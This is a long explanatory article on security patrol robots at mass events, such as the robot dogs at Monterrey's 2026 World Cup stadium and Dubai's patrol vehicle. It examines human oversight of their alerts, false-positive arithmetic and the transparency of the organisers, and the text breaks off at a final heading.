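# Security patrol robots at mass events and the limits of human oversight

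## What patrol robots do at events, and the terms needed to judge them

Security patrol robots are mobile machines with cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and a radio link that let people in a control room watch, listen and speak remotely. Most roll on wheels or walk on four legs, and a few are humanoid. At a large event they can inspect a suspicious package before a person goes near it, look into a blocked corridor, or show the control room where a crowd is getting too dense. The four K9-X robot dogs that the Mexican city of Guadalupe introduced around its 2026 World Cup stadium have night vision and can give voice warnings. Knightscope, an American maker of wheeled robots, offers recorded messages, an alarm and an intercom that lets a remote operator talk to people in front of the robot.

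Nearly all of these robots are semi-autonomous, meaning they do part of the work themselves, such as walking, avoiding obstacles or flagging events, while a person does the rest or can take over. Where the person comes in matters a great deal when the robot is wrong, and the easiest way to see this is to follow a single alert from start to finish.

### From sensor to officer

*Force Multiplier*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a minor incident in an American shopping centre after hours, with no crowd present. A robot's thermal camera detected strong heat from a kiosk, and the robot alerted the command centre. The centre sent a guard, who found a curling iron that somebody had left plugged in.

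At a large event, the chain from detection to response usually has six links: a sensor, detection software, an alert, a reviewer who looks at it, a dispatcher who sends help, and an officer on the spot. One person may do two of these jobs. A person makes a decision at every link, though often weeks before the event.

A robot's patrol route and camera angle determine what the system can detect. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026), Zhou, Park and colleagues describe software for patrol-robot video that they worked on with six American police agencies and had nine officers try. The officers found that many of the events the software missed were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the picture.

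The detection software then checks the images for anything that deserves attention. Behaviour detection looks for what people do (running, fighting, loitering) rather than who they are. A programmer may define the event, for example a suitcase with nobody beside it for one minute. Or the software may learn what a scene normally looks like and flag whatever differs, without anyone having defined a danger. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, points out that such anomaly detectors confuse the rare with the dangerous. The standard test videos, for example, label a bicycle on a footpath as an anomaly. Even when an event is well defined, its significance depends on the place. One officer told Zhou and colleagues that a gathering nobody minds in public may count as suspicious loitering on private property.

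An alert contains whatever its designers chose to include. In Zhou and colleagues' system, that was the type of event, a description, a reason, a still image and a confidence level of high, medium or low. The reviewer uses this information, and the video if there is time, to decide whether to dismiss the alert or pass it on, and how to word it. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard*, which an American industry body wrote for burglar alarms, gives the reviewer five levels to choose from. Level 0 means no call, level 2 means a person whose intent is unknown, and level 4 means a confirmed threat to life. Picking level 4 when level 2 was right would strongly influence how the police arrive.

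The dispatcher decides whom to send, how urgently, and what to tell them. For weapons and similar threats, The Monitoring Association's *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025) separates weapons that a human has confirmed from those that no human has. This distinction is sensible, but several of the standard's definitions weaken it by allowing confirmation "by a human or analytics". A dispatcher told that a weapon is "confirmed" therefore still has to ask whether a human confirmed it.

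The officer on the spot decides what to do about the person or object in front of them. They are often the first in the chain to see the scene in person, and no one after them can catch a mistake.

### Moving, detecting and reporting

Salespeople and journalists use the word "autonomous" for largely unrelated abilities. Autonomy of movement is the ability to get about without a driver. In *Robot Dogs at the World Cup*, the University of Liverpool engineer David Batty explains that robot dogs are usually called autonomous in this sense, meaning that they balance, avoid obstacles or follow a planned route while people remain responsible for decisions. Autonomy of detection is the ability to flag an event that nobody was watching for at that moment. Autonomy of reporting is the ability to send the alert to the police or the public, by call, message or siren, before anyone has approved it.

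A robot may have one of these without the others. KTNV's local television report *Robotic drone dogs powered by artificial intelligence aim to provide new security* describes an Asylon Robotics robot dog on the Las Vegas Strip that can walk by itself while operators watch its video around the clock. If the operators did all the noticing, the robot would have only autonomy of movement. An operator can also drive a robot by teleoperation, using its cameras and a hand controller, while software searches the same video for fights. Detection software can also run on a fixed camera, which does not move.

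Mixed designs, which automate some steps and leave others to people, are common. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, from a student project for patrolling a building, describes software that automatically flags a person who is lying down, loitering or trespassing and redirects the robot to the place. An officer then checks the live picture and notifies the police if the emergency is real. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, proposes sending a robot to check alarms from fences or weapon detectors, on a programmed mission or by teleoperation, and concedes that such alarms are often false. In that arrangement, other equipment makes the detection and the robot gives the reviewer a view of the scene.

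*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a patrol robot that, after identifying an anomaly, triggered phone calls, emails and a siren by itself, though the calls were only simulated. Commercial products automate less of the response, to varying degrees. Asylon Robotics advertises software that sends a drone or ground robot to an alarm "before a human ever has to act" and then classifies, logs and routes what the cameras detect. But its vice president told KTNV that a call to the police would come "with human direction".

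Buyers and bystanders should judge these abilities separately because each fails in its own way, and skill at one is no evidence of skill at another. For example, a robot that can steer around a pushchair may be very bad at telling a fight from a dance. A movement error can knock someone over, while a detection error can produce a wrong alert. Whether anyone checks that alert before the police act on it depends on the reporting arrangements.

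### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases from the debate about autonomous weapons describe those arrangements. In *The End of the Loop*, a law article on military AI, DiNapoli (2026) sees the phrases' appeal but notes that "human in the loop" generally conveys "a degree of direct human involvement", which doesn't specify how much involvement or when.

A human is in the loop if nothing happens after an alert until the reviewer approves it. A human is on the loop if the alert goes straight to the dispatcher, or the siren sounds at once, but the reviewer can step in to stop it. One robot can have both arrangements. For example, its makers might let it play a warning message by itself but require approval for a call to the police.

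Oversight by a human on the loop depends on whether that person can intervene in time. The Monitoring Association requires its monitoring centres to contact the emergency agency and cancel the response if later information indicates no emergency. This is a good rule, but it helps only if the cancellation reaches the officers before they act. Human Rights Watch made the general point about weapons in 2012, when it counted some systems with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

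When a human is in the loop, the weak point is that the operator may approve actions too readily. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. This tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking is called automation bias.

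It can be hard to tell afterwards what part a machine played in an incident. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), the report of a committee that French law set up to assess automated video analysis, describes a case involving fixed cameras on the French railways. Software alerted an operator to a person entering a tunnel closed to the public. The operator saw the offence on live video and called a railway security team. The official record of the offence names the operator but not the software. The committee finds this natural, since a human did observe the offence, but a reader of the record would not know that the operator was looking at that camera because of an alert.

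Under both arrangements, a reviewer can reject an alert, but nobody reviews an incident the robot fails to flag unless someone is watching the video anyway.

### How often an alert is right

Take an abandoned bag as the event sought. If there is such a bag and the system raises an alert, that is a true positive. An alert without an abandoned bag is a false positive, and an abandoned bag without an alert is a false negative. No bag and no alert is a true negative. Three rates follow from these counts:

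- Sensitivity, which computer scientists also call recall, is the share of real events that raise an alert: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert anyway: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: true positives divided by all alerts.

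The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false positives, where the software misreads the scene, from operational ones, where the software works as configured but staff have no reason to act. Operational false positives include alerts about a maintenance worker in a forbidden zone or a suitcase whose owner is standing just outside the picture. An alert is operationally useful only if it is correct and gives someone a reason to act.

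Vendors like to quote sensitivity, but a reviewer lives with precision, and precision depends on something no vendor controls. This is the base rate, meaning how common the event is among everything the system examines. The relation is a form of Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The first product is the share of all cases that produce a correct alert, and the last is the share that produce a false alert.

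Suppose, as an invented example, that a stadium holds 50,000 spectators, 10 of whom are doing what the system looks for, and that the software assesses each spectator once. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 9 of the 10 and about 500 of the other 49,990. Of the roughly 509 alerts, 9 are correct, a precision of about 1.8%. Over a three-hour event, the reviewer would get an alert about every 21 seconds.

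Accuracy alone does not show any of this. Software that never raised an alert would classify 99.98% of these spectators correctly but be useless, so Zhou and colleagues report precision and recall instead.

Better sensitivity hardly helps. If the system caught all ten people, precision would rise only to about 2%. A lower false positive rate changes the picture completely, as the same invented stadium shows with sensitivity held at 90%:

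| False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 5 | 64% |

For half the alerts to be correct, the software could afford to be wrong about only one harmless spectator in some 5,500.

Crowds make the problem worse, first because every additional harmless person is another chance for a false alert. If the same ten people were among 5,000 spectators instead of 50,000, the original 1% rate would give about 50 false alerts, and precision would be 15%. Video software also assesses each person repeatedly. If it assessed all 50,000 spectators ten times in an afternoon, the expected number of false alerts would be about 5,000, with still only ten people to find.

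Rashidi measured how many false alarms software can raise when it judges every frame. He used deliberately simple anomaly detectors on four sets of fixed-camera video from walkways and campuses, none of it from a mass event. At ten frames a second, with the threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal frames, the detectors averaged about 26,000 false alarms an hour even on scenes they had learned. A commercial product would merge neighbouring frames into one alert and would probably use a better detector, so that figure is not an estimate for a stadium. The detectors also did worse on unfamiliar scenes, which is more worrying for a patrol robot because its scene changes constantly as it moves. On a standard score where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.70 on familiar scenes and 0.50 on unfamiliar ones.

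Lowering the false positive rate is also harder than the table suggests. The simplest method is to raise the threshold so that the software reacts only to stronger signs. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a stricter system raises fewer false alerts but may miss real events. If a stricter setting at the invented stadium cut the false positive rate to 0.1% but also cut sensitivity to 50%, precision would be about 9%, and the system would miss five of the ten people.

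Zhou and colleagues encountered this trade-off in real robot video of incidents that actors staged on a campus. Google's Gemini 2.0, a model since superseded, had a precision of 77% by day and found 35% of the abnormal segments. Their own system, which they built on a version of the same model and set to flag more freely, found 53%, but its precision fell to 51%. They accepted more false alerts because these take an officer some time to check, while a missed incident leaves a threat unnoticed. But about a third of their video segments contained an incident. If only one in 5,000 did, nearly all of the same software's alerts would be false.

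The same caution applies to any precision figure from a laboratory. The robot that placed its own emergency calls had a reported precision of 91.2%, from 114 correct detections in 125 trials. That is a share of trials, which equals precision only if every trial produced an alert, and it is a poor guide to precision in a place where almost nothing is wrong. In the field, false negatives are hard to count. The Comité d'évaluation notes that people have to watch all the video and compare what they see with what the software flagged. Few operators have the staff for that, so the true sensitivity of a working system is often unknown.

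The reviewer ultimately determines which alerts reach the police. Six of the nine officers in Zhou and colleagues' study could dismiss many false alerts at a glance, but they were reviewing recorded video in their own offices, with no match going on. Suppose the reviewer at the invented stadium is very good and rejects 95% of the false alerts. About 25 false alerts still go to the dispatcher, along with at most nine real ones.

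## Robot dogs at the 2026 World Cup

Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for the real stadium that Guadalupe's four K9-X robot dogs patrolled in June 2026, because the municipality has not published how many alerts the robots raised or how many were correct. It has also never made clear whether software raised any of the alerts.

### Two deaths and a purchase

Guadalupe, which borders Monterrey in northern Mexico, is home to the Estadio BBVA, renamed Estadio Monterrey for the tournament. In 2025 criminals shot dead two Guadalupe police officers who had entered a house, according to Newsbeast's *Τα ρομποτικά σκυλιά που αλλάζουν την ασφάλεια στα γήπεδα του Μουντιάλ*, a Greek summary of reporting by the sports publication The Athletic. The mayor, Héctor García, said the idea for the robots came from those deaths. In Mexico News Daily's *Robot dog pack will guard fans at Monterrey's World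 Cup stadium* (2026), he said the city wanted a technological system to go in before people did.

García presented the unit on 9 February 2026. The four robots cost about 2.5 million pesos, or roughly $145,000, and carry cameras, night vision and a loudspeaker but no weapons. The municipality did not name the manufacturer. The German technology site heise reported in *FIFA World Cup 2026* that they appeared to be the Go2, a model from the Chinese company Unitree, with extra equipment for police use. eWeek's *'Robot Dogs' to Lead First Response During 2026 World Cup* later captioned a municipal photograph "Unitree Go2 robot dogs" without that caveat. The identification may well be right, but journalists inferred it, so the Go2's specifications are not a reliable guide to what Guadalupe bought.

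The municipality introduced the robots with a video of a staged search. EWN's *Robot dogs to help Mexican police at 2026 World Cup* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes a robot walking through an abandoned building and climbing stairs "with some difficulty" while officers creep behind it and watch its video feed. When the robot finds an armed man, a voice from its loudspeaker orders him to drop his gun. The video fairly demonstrates the job García had described after the shootings, but not behaviour detection, because the police had sent the robot in to find an armed man and were watching its feed when it did.

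A few days later the robots worked at their first match, a CONCACAF Champions Cup game between Monterrey and the Guatemalan club Xelajú. (Mexico News Daily says it was on the Wednesday, other outlets the Thursday.) Infobae's *Así son los perros robot para fortalecer la seguridad en Nuevo León* (2026) reports that municipal officers took them around the entrances and gathering areas, then through corridors inside the stadium. Before the game, officers also used the robots to check under parked vehicles. Only about 10,000 people attended, and the authorities expected more than 53,000 at each World Cup match, so the game was a poor test of how the robots would cope in a dense crowd.

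### What happened at the matches

The stadium hosted four World Cup matches between 14 and 29 June. La Razón's *Así son los perros robot que usan en Monterrey en pleno Mundial* (2026) describes the robots patrolling outside before the gates opened, alongside the National Guard, municipal police and private guards. In a February interview in Diario Libre's *Perros robots reforzarán la seguridad durante los partidos del Mundial* (2026), Miguel Zepeda, who runs the municipal command centre, had said the robots would make rounds before each match to look for anything unusual.

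The fullest account comes from The Athletic, whose journalists followed three officers with three robots at the last of the four matches, Netherlands against Morocco. Fans touched the robots and posed for pictures with them. The officers showed off tricks, such as making a robot stand on its front legs. A real police dog backed away from the robots, then grew curious. The robots seem to have worked well as public relations, though Newsbeast adds that some people remained wary.

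Guadalupe's head of public security, Alfredo Fabela Pacheco, gave the only official account of the robots' results to reach the press. He said they had detected no incident that turned into violence during the tournament, but had alerted the authorities to large gatherings, which turned out to be fans celebrating. He called the programme very successful and said the robots often help to prevent confrontations.

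The reported results do not easily support that verdict. If the robots were meant to report large gatherings, the alerts were correct but gave the police nothing to do, which makes them operational false positives in the Comité d'évaluation's terms. If the robots were meant to report fights or rising tension, the alerts were wrong. Fabela did not say how many alerts of either kind there were, and nobody has published a comparison with incidents that human officers noticed and the robots missed. The patrols may have prevented violence by calming quarrels, but the results would look the same if no quarrel had started near a robot.

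The tournament did not test García's most ambitious promise either, that the robots would intervene in fights and with drunk people before any officer did. An unarmed robot can intervene only by filming, speaking or getting in the way, and no report describes K9-X doing any of these in a real fight.

Some of the pictures from the stadium show robots from a different programme, run by Fuerza Civil, the state police of Nuevo León. The force had four robot dogs, made by the Chinese firm Deep Robotics and supplied by a Monterrey company, according to Excélsior's *Perros robot colaboran en la vigilancia por el Mundial 2026*. It tested them in a city park and planned to use them at mass events around Monterrey, including the official fan festival. Each has a camera that rotates 360 degrees, a range of one kilometre and about three hours of battery life. Gulf News' *The FIFA World Cup has robot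 security dogs in Mexico*, an article about K9-X, used a photograph of a state police robot outside the stadium on 13 June. Spectators could easily have confused the two programmes as well, and anyone with a complaint about a robot would first have had to find out which police force operated it.

### Whether any software was looking for trouble

At the launch, the municipality said the robots could detect unusual behaviour or objects, identify abnormal crowding and immediately alert the security and civil protection services. N+'s *Así Son los 'Perros Robot' que Cuidarán el Mundial en Nuevo León* reproduces the claim from a press release. WIRED wrote that the robots alert police "when the system deems necessary" but "do not make decisions". These statements are compatible if "decisions" means decisions about how to respond, but the system still assesses the people in front of it before it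 alerts police.

Other descriptions suggest that software does little. El Cronista reports that an officer operates each robot remotely, using a mobile phone as the screen and a controller like a games console's. heise describes the robots as purely the eyes, ears and mouthpiece of the police. Neither description rules out detection software, but both make it possible that "the robot detects" was shorthand for an officer noticing something on a phone.

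Three arrangements would fit what officials said. In the first, software on the robot analyses behaviour. Newsbeast supports this most directly, reporting that the robots have face recognition and behaviour analysis that can detect rising tension in a group. In its account, video then goes to the command centre, where Fabela's team judges whether it shows violence or a celebration. topontiki.gr's *Μουντιάλ 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same account, with the same details, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

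In the second arrangement, the robot only sends video, and a program at the command centre examines it. In TUDN's *El Estadio Monterrey tendrá perros robot en el Mundial 2026, ¿qué hacen?*, García mentioned "very modern" software at the command centre, but he described it as an investment separate from the drones and robots and did not explain what it does. The third arrangement has no detection software. The officer with the controller sees a crowd and reports it to the command centre.

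Fabela's remark that the robots alerted the authorities to large gatherings is consistent with all three. Officials have not publicly named a detection program, listed the behaviours it is designed to detect or released a test of it. It is therefore unknown whether one ran at the World Cup, and the claim that K9-X detects unusual behaviour remains unproven. Face recognition is also poorly documented. The launch announcement did not list it among the robots' equipment, and it appears only in the later press accounts.

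The role of human oversight at this stadium depended on whether an officer or software first noticed the gatherings. If an officer did, the command centre was reviewing a colleague's observation. It was the first human check if software flagged them, with a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Software would also have needed testing at the stadium, from a moving robot, because Rashidi's detectors performed badly on unfamiliar scenes.

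### What the job asks of the officer

If an officer had to notice everything, that person had to steer the robot, watch its video, speak through its loudspeaker and judge what people were doing, sometimes within the same few seconds.

Steering needs almost constant attention in a crowd, particularly when fans walk up to touch the robot. Newsbeast gives its top speed as 20 kilometres an hour. If an officer stopped watching the path for two seconds to study a face or a scuffle, the robot would travel about 11 metres at that speed. At walking pace it would travel nearly three metres, which is enough to reach a child who has come over for a photograph. Automatic obstacle avoidance would help, and heise lists it among the Go2's functions, but nobody has said whether the police had it or used it.

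Steering the robot safely can conflict with watching for trouble. The officer wants the camera on the ground ahead when steering, but a fight may be off to one side and only partly visible from a camera at dog height, so the officer has to stop or turn the robot. Speaking to people also takes attention, because the officer has to choose the words, make sure people have heard them over the noise and listen for an answer. Telling a shove from a rough hug after a goal usually requires watching for several seconds without interruption and knowing what happened just before.

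The officers told The Athletic that the robots were fairly easy to handle after a few months' training, and compared handling them to playing a video game. Their account is believable about steering, but it is little evidence of how well they could judge a crowd at the same time. No one has published a measurement of that ability for K9-X operators.

The work is more manageable if the officer drives the robot and Fabela's team in the command centre judges what the camera shows. But the team sees only what the driver points the camera at, and has to ask for another angle while the scene is changing. On an ordinary patrol outside a stadium, the driver is often close enough to look up from the phone and see more than the camera shows. Nobody can safely do that inside a building with a gunman. The robots are therefore most useful in that situation, which prompted their purchase, and add much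 less on a patrol around the gates.

The robots didn't obviously save staff. Each K9-X needs its own operator, so three robots occupied three officers. This is labor-intensive, but it avoids the difficulty of one person supervising several robots.

### The control link

Every form of oversight described so far depends on the radio link between the robot and its operator. In 2025, security researchers reported flaws in Unitree robots, some of which could let an outsider take control. It is unknown whether any of these flaws affected K9-X, because the robot's model has only been inferred and Guadalupe has not explained how it secures the radio link.

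An attacker who could send commands would take away the officer's ability to stop the robot, leaving a human "on the loop" in name only. An attacker who controlled the loudspeaker could give a crowd false orders in what sounded like a police voice, such as telling people to leave by an exit that was already full. Tampering with the video would be harder to notice. Even with careful review, the command centre might then see events that were not happening, or a quiet corridor where there was a fire.

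A link can also fail without an attacker, for example if the robot walks out of range or behind thick concrete. The operator needs to know at once that the picture has frozen, and the robot needs a safe default action. Stopping is usually sensible, though not in a narrow exit. A police force could publish its rule for lost connections without helping anyone break into the system.

### Spot in Dallas and New Jersey

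FIFA, football's world governing body, used robot dogs for a narrower job. Its robotics sponsor Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, provided four Spot robots. Axios (2026) reported that two went to the International Broadcast Center in a Dallas convention centre and two to MetLife Stadium in New Jersey, which hosted eight matches. The Dallas site was a workplace for broadcasters and had no football crowd.

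Hyundai Motor said the robots would patrol autonomously and monitor and inspect the site in real time. FIFA told the Miami Herald that they would protect assets and report physical threats "for further human intervention". Boston Dynamics also mentioned suspicious packages and hazardous materials. These tasks concern places and objects much more than spectators' behaviour.

Unlike Guadalupe, the manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, has described what an alert involves. It says that when Spot detects a person on a security patrol, the robot pauses, switches on its lights, takes ordinary, panoramic and thermal images, triggers an alert and continues along its route. The company offers this to customers who want extra monitoring of their premises outside working hours. Alerts are useful in that setting because almost anyone Spot finds in a locked corridor at night is worth checking, but at a full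 stadium they would go off constantly.

The robot then moves on, so the reviewer has to decide from the images or send the robot back. Boston Dynamics says its latest features suited FIFA's needs, but its general product description does not show which settings FIFA used, or at what hours.

In early June, people posted videos of Spot robots and claimed that the robots were scanning faces. Futurism describes one clip in which a robot tilts its body back and forth in front of the person filming, as if inspecting them. Boston Dynamics replied that the robots "do not have facial recognition capabilities". FIFA confirmed this, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *World Cup 'Robot Dogs' Put Stadium Security Tech on Display*. Futurism placed the sightings at AT&T Stadium in Arlington, near Dallas, which was not one of the two sites that FIFA and Hyundai had named. Either the reported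 location was wrong or a robot had appeared outside the announced deployment.

Spot's maker specifically denied that the robot has face recognition, and no evidence has emerged against the denial. But a separate program could in principle search recorded video for faces later, so a complete answer would also cover who keeps the recordings and what they may use them for. The wider worry had some basis, because face recognition was present elsewhere at the tournament. The University of Georgia's *Soccer Fans, You're Being Watched* reports that Boston's stadium was introducing it so that registered fans could enter and pay with their faces, and that the stadiums in Miami and Atlanta were deploying similar technology. Oddly, the rumour was about Spot, while press reports that K9-X had face recognition caused no comparable alarm.

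### What the organisers told the public

According to Batty's summary, FIFA's Human Rights Framework for the 2026 tournament sets out the need to protect people's dignity and to address the privacy risks of personal data, surveillance and AI. These aims are sensible but too general to settle whether a particular robot may record a particular crowd, or how long anyone may keep the video.

Batty wants organisers to publish what a system does, who operates it, what data it collects, who manages the data and how people can challenge mistakes. He also argues that crowd safety mostly depends on conditions, such as a blocked exit or an overcrowded gate, which software can assess without identifying anyone. His example is a 2020 trial in a Singapore park, where Spot estimated visitor numbers to support social distancing and the government's technology agency said it would collect no personal data.

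For Spot, the organisers answered his first two points reasonably well. They gave the sites, the general tasks and the user (FIFA's security staff), and they denied using face recognition. In its statement to the Miami Herald, FIFA did not address video storage or the correction of mistakes. Guadalupe published the price, the number of robots and a list of their abilities. It did not name the manufacturer or the detection software, so nobody outside the police can check whether the robots have those abilities.

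San Pedro Garza García, another Mexican municipality in the Monterrey area, nevertheless began using robot dogs in parks and squares in July 2026. The city describes their role in comparatively modest terms, saying that they send live video to the command centre and supplement police officers (Aguilar, 2026, *Incorpora San Pedro perros robot a labores de vigilancia pública*).

In August, the governor of the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí announced robot dogs for the state's annual fair and said they could detect everyone who was behaving badly. *Perros en reserva*, an opinion column in Pulso, mocks this claim as exaggeration. The state security ministry later described the robots as remotely operated machines that transmit images to command centres. Pulso's *"De adorno" perros robot de la Fenapo* reported that the robots were doing acrobatics at the fair's police stand and had not yet started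 operational work.

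## Robots that raise alerts themselves, in Dubai and Hangzhou

Dubai Police are clearer than Guadalupe about whether they use software to detect incidents. They say their DPR2, a driverless electric patrol vehicle, recognises fights, thefts and people carrying blades, and automatically alerts the police operations room. At the 2026 marathon in Hangzhou, China, a humanoid robot detected unsafe road crossings and played warnings by itself.

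### The Dubai patrol vehicle

Micropolis is the Dubai company that develops DPR2 with the police. Its founder, Fareed Aljawhari, says in Abu Dhabi SME Hub's *Rise of the Machines* that the company built Microspot, a surveillance program for fixed cameras, in 2018, and that the police then asked for mobile patrols. In The National's *Dubai robot maker to triple workforce* (2024), he listed the program's five parts as face recognition, number-plate recognition, behaviour analysis, "criminal logic" and a "suspect matrix", but did not explain the last two.

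The vehicle started work on 15 October 2025 at Global Village, a busy seasonal attraction rather than a single mass event. *Dubai Police deploys Robocop at Global Village* (Ali, 2025) describes it moving along the avenues and open spaces, linked to the operations room. The police showed an upgraded version at the World Police Summit on 16–18 November 2026. *Polícia de Dubai mostra robô de patrulha e mapa com IA* (Gazeta News, 2026) reports that it mainly patrols residential districts.

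Gulf News (2026) reports that the automatic alert enables officers "to take the necessary action". A Micropolis representative told Sputnik Arabic, a Russian state news outlet, in May 2026 that operations-centre staff receive live video. Staff can therefore check an alert, but neither account says whether anyone must do so before a patrol car sets off. Without that information, it is impossible to tell whether DPR2 has a human in the loop or only on the loop.

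Neither the police nor Micropolis has given accuracy figures with these announcements. Aljawhari told Smart Cities Dive that the trouble with Dubai is that it is "a super safe city", and added, "We need some action." Good figures would be hard to get because the city has few street fights, which gives developers few chances to measure how many the software misses. The rarity of fights will also lower the software's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct.

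The company's prospectus, which MarketBeat reproduces, says the police supplied "dummy data" for machine learning but doesn't define the phrase. If the data came from staged or invented scenes, the software needs separate testing on real ones.

### Traffic duty at the Hangzhou Marathon

The humanoid, Hangxing No. 2, had a much narrower job. DEEP Robotics made it, as well as the Nuevo León state police's robot dogs, and most public information about the deployment comes from the company's press release (DEEP Robotics, 2026). On 1 November 2026, the company placed humanoids at four locations around the Huanglong Sports Center, where 36,000 runners started the race.

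At junctions near the start, Hangxing No. 2 looked for pedestrians crossing unsafely and vehicles forcing their way through. It played safety reminders and made standard traffic-control gestures automatically, while police officers dealt with disputes and emergencies. The robots also followed set patrol routes and answered questions about directions and facilities.

Letting the robot give a spoken reminder without approval seems reasonable, since a pedestrian who gets one by mistake loses only a few seconds. A mistaken gesture to a driver could do more harm. The press release does not explain whether the gestures depend on what the robot detects, or who receives the "early warnings" it also mentions.

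DEEP Robotics says it tried the robots at busy junctions during a holiday in early October, and in a wetland park in sustained rain. On 25 October, it tested them at a music festival with about 37,000 spectators, where its checks included whether a person could take over remotely. The company prudently avoided extreme obstacle-avoidance tests in dense crowds. It says the robots met the required performance criteria but gives neither the criteria nor the results. Most of the tests it describes concern whether the machines kept working, and it doesn't report how often their warnings were correct.

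Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots join traffic police at China’s Hangzhou Marathon* (2026) cites a Global Times report in which a company representative called marathon security a good first job for robots because the tasks are repetitive. That is a fair argument for using robots to give the reminders, but a much weaker one for using them to detect thefts or fights, which vary more in appearance.

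### Who sees the alert first

Two other systems, neither of them at a mass event, put a private security worker between the robot and the police. One, a wheeled robot, began a public trial on 19 June 2026 at a large bus terminal in Kuala Lumpur. According to The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL’s bus terminal*, it detects unattended bags, smoking, blocked paths, overcrowding and people lying on the ground. A controller assesses each alert and can speak through the robot or send the nearest guard.

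The other is the robot dog that Asylon Robotics operates on the Citizens Bank campus in Rhode Island. Security Management's *Prioritizing Patrols* describes how the robot and a drone take turns patrolling for about 16 hours a day, looking for open doors, overheating or idling vehicles, and people who appear to be loitering or hiding. Their alerts go to an Asylon analyst, who phones the bank's control room. The bank's staff then decide whether to send a guard or call the police.

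| Robot | Examples of what it detects | Who gets the alert first | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR2, Dubai | Fights, thefts, blades, wanted faces | Police operations room | Police response |
| Hangxing No. 2, Hangzhou | Unsafe crossings, vehicles forcing through | The pedestrian or driver; no staff recipient named | Officers handle complex incidents |
| Kuala Lumpur terminal robot | Unattended bags, smoking, overcrowding | Security controller | Controller may send a guard |
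| Asylon robot dog, Citizens Bank | Loitering, hiding, open doors | Asylon analyst | Bank staff choose the response |

Of the four arrangements, only Asylon's clearly has two reviewers check an alert before the police are involved. A second reviewer adds little, however, if they only hear the first one's conclusion over the phone, so they need to see the picture as well.

In ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out*, people watch the robot dogs' video and start any response, so the robots may detect less than they appear to. On 24 December 2023, for example, a robot at a Californian utility yard came across a woman who had cut through the fence, and an operator watching its video alerted the guards.

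In March 2026, Asylon announced DroneIQ Overwatch, software due that year that would search the video first and pass anomalies to an analyst. The analyst would check those anomalies instead of watching all the video, which could save much tedious work but might leave nobody to notice what the software missed.

### How software turns video into an alert

Micropolis and DEEP Robotics have said little about their methods, but research systems for analysing people's behaviour commonly begin with the same three steps. A detector finds the people in each video frame and draws a box around each one. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so the software treats the person at the gate now as the same person who was at the kerb two seconds ago. A pose estimator then marks joints such as elbows, hips and knees, which reduces each person to a moving stick figure.

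Mistakes at these early steps carry through to the alert. If two people pass close together and the tracker swaps their identities, the software records two sudden changes of direction that never happened.

A detector's score can also reflect video quality rather than behaviour. *Auditing Observation-Quality Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Person-Centered Motion* (2026) compared scores based on how people moved with scores based only on how well the software had observed them. With all three types of classifier tested, observation quality alone scored as well as movement or better. Movement scored higher only after the researchers balanced the videos for quality. Some detectors that seem to recognise violence may therefore owe part of their score to how people appeared on camera.

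Once the software has its boxes, tracks or stick figures, developers have four main ways to get from there to an alert.

They can write a fixed rule. One of the simplest is that Spot raises an alert for any person it detects off-hours. Staff can understand and test a rule, but it covers only the situations its writers foresaw.

A second option is to train a classifier to distinguish fights, thefts and ordinary scenes, using labelled examples of each. The labels are often coarse. UCF-Crime, a collection of long surveillance videos, covers 13 kinds of event, from violence to road accidents, but each label applies to a whole video, so the classifier must also learn which part of the video shows the event.

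Other developers train a model only on video of ordinary activity, then use it to score new footage by its difference from the training video. This way, they don't need to collect examples of every crime, but a street performer may score as high as an assault.

The newest approach uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (2026) describes several versions. In LAVAD, one model writes captions for video frames, and a language model uses the captions to score how abnormal the scene is. VERA learns questions that direct the model to visible clues.

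The same paper studies a design that could suit robots with a limited radio link. A small filter near the camera sends only selected videos to a large model on a server, so the large model cannot correct the filter's misses. If the filter passed on 90% of real incidents and the large model recognised 80% of those, the whole system would catch 72%.

*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that vision-language models often failed to recognise crime when researchers simply asked them to find anomalies, and described disturbing scenes in milder terms. The paper attributes this to training data in which ordinary scenes far outnumber crimes. Its remedy is to have one model describe the scene like a witness while another asks follow-up questions like a detective. Newer models may need less help, and a model that developers push hard to look for crime could mistake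 a rough hug for an assault.

The text these models write helps reviewers, who can compare it with the picture. It can also encourage automation bias, because a fluent sentence about "two men fighting" reads like a witness statement even when the software has misread the scene. Micropolis's representative told Sputnik Arabic that the Dubai robots provide a precise and comprehensive description of any emergency. Reviewers there would do well to watch the video before reading the description.

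### From a benchmark score to alarms per hour

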